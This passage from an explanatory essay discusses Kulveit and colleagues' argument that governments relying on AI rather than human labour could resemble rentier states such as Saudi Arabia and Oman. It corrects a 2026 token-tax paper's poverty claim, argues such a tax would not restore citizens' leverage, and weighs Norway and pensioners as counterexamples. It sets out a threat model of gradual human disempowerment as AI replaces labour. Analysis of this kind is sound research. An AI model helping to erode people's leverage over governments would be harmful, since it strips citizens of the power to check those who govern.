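Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxing their citizens. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman, for example, have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies for citizens. Both countries are evidence that people can receive a lot from a state while having little power to bargain with it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also makes the comparison, but it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live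 in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

The same paper proposes taxing the use of AI models before governments lose the incentive to care for their citizens. Such a tax could pay for benefits if many people lost their jobs, but it wouldn't make the state depend on people again, because it would give the government another source of income that didn't come from their work.

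Norway is a partial counterexample, because it was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil in 1969 and has remained one. Retired people are another. They do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies protect their pensions because they vote in large numbers. Both examples suggest that people can keep bargaining power after a state stops needing their labour, as long as elections still decide who governs. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government that needed its people less would lose less by weakening those elections. A coalition that wanted lasting influence would therefore do well to secure legal powers, such as a right to force a public vote, while governments still depend on its members' work.
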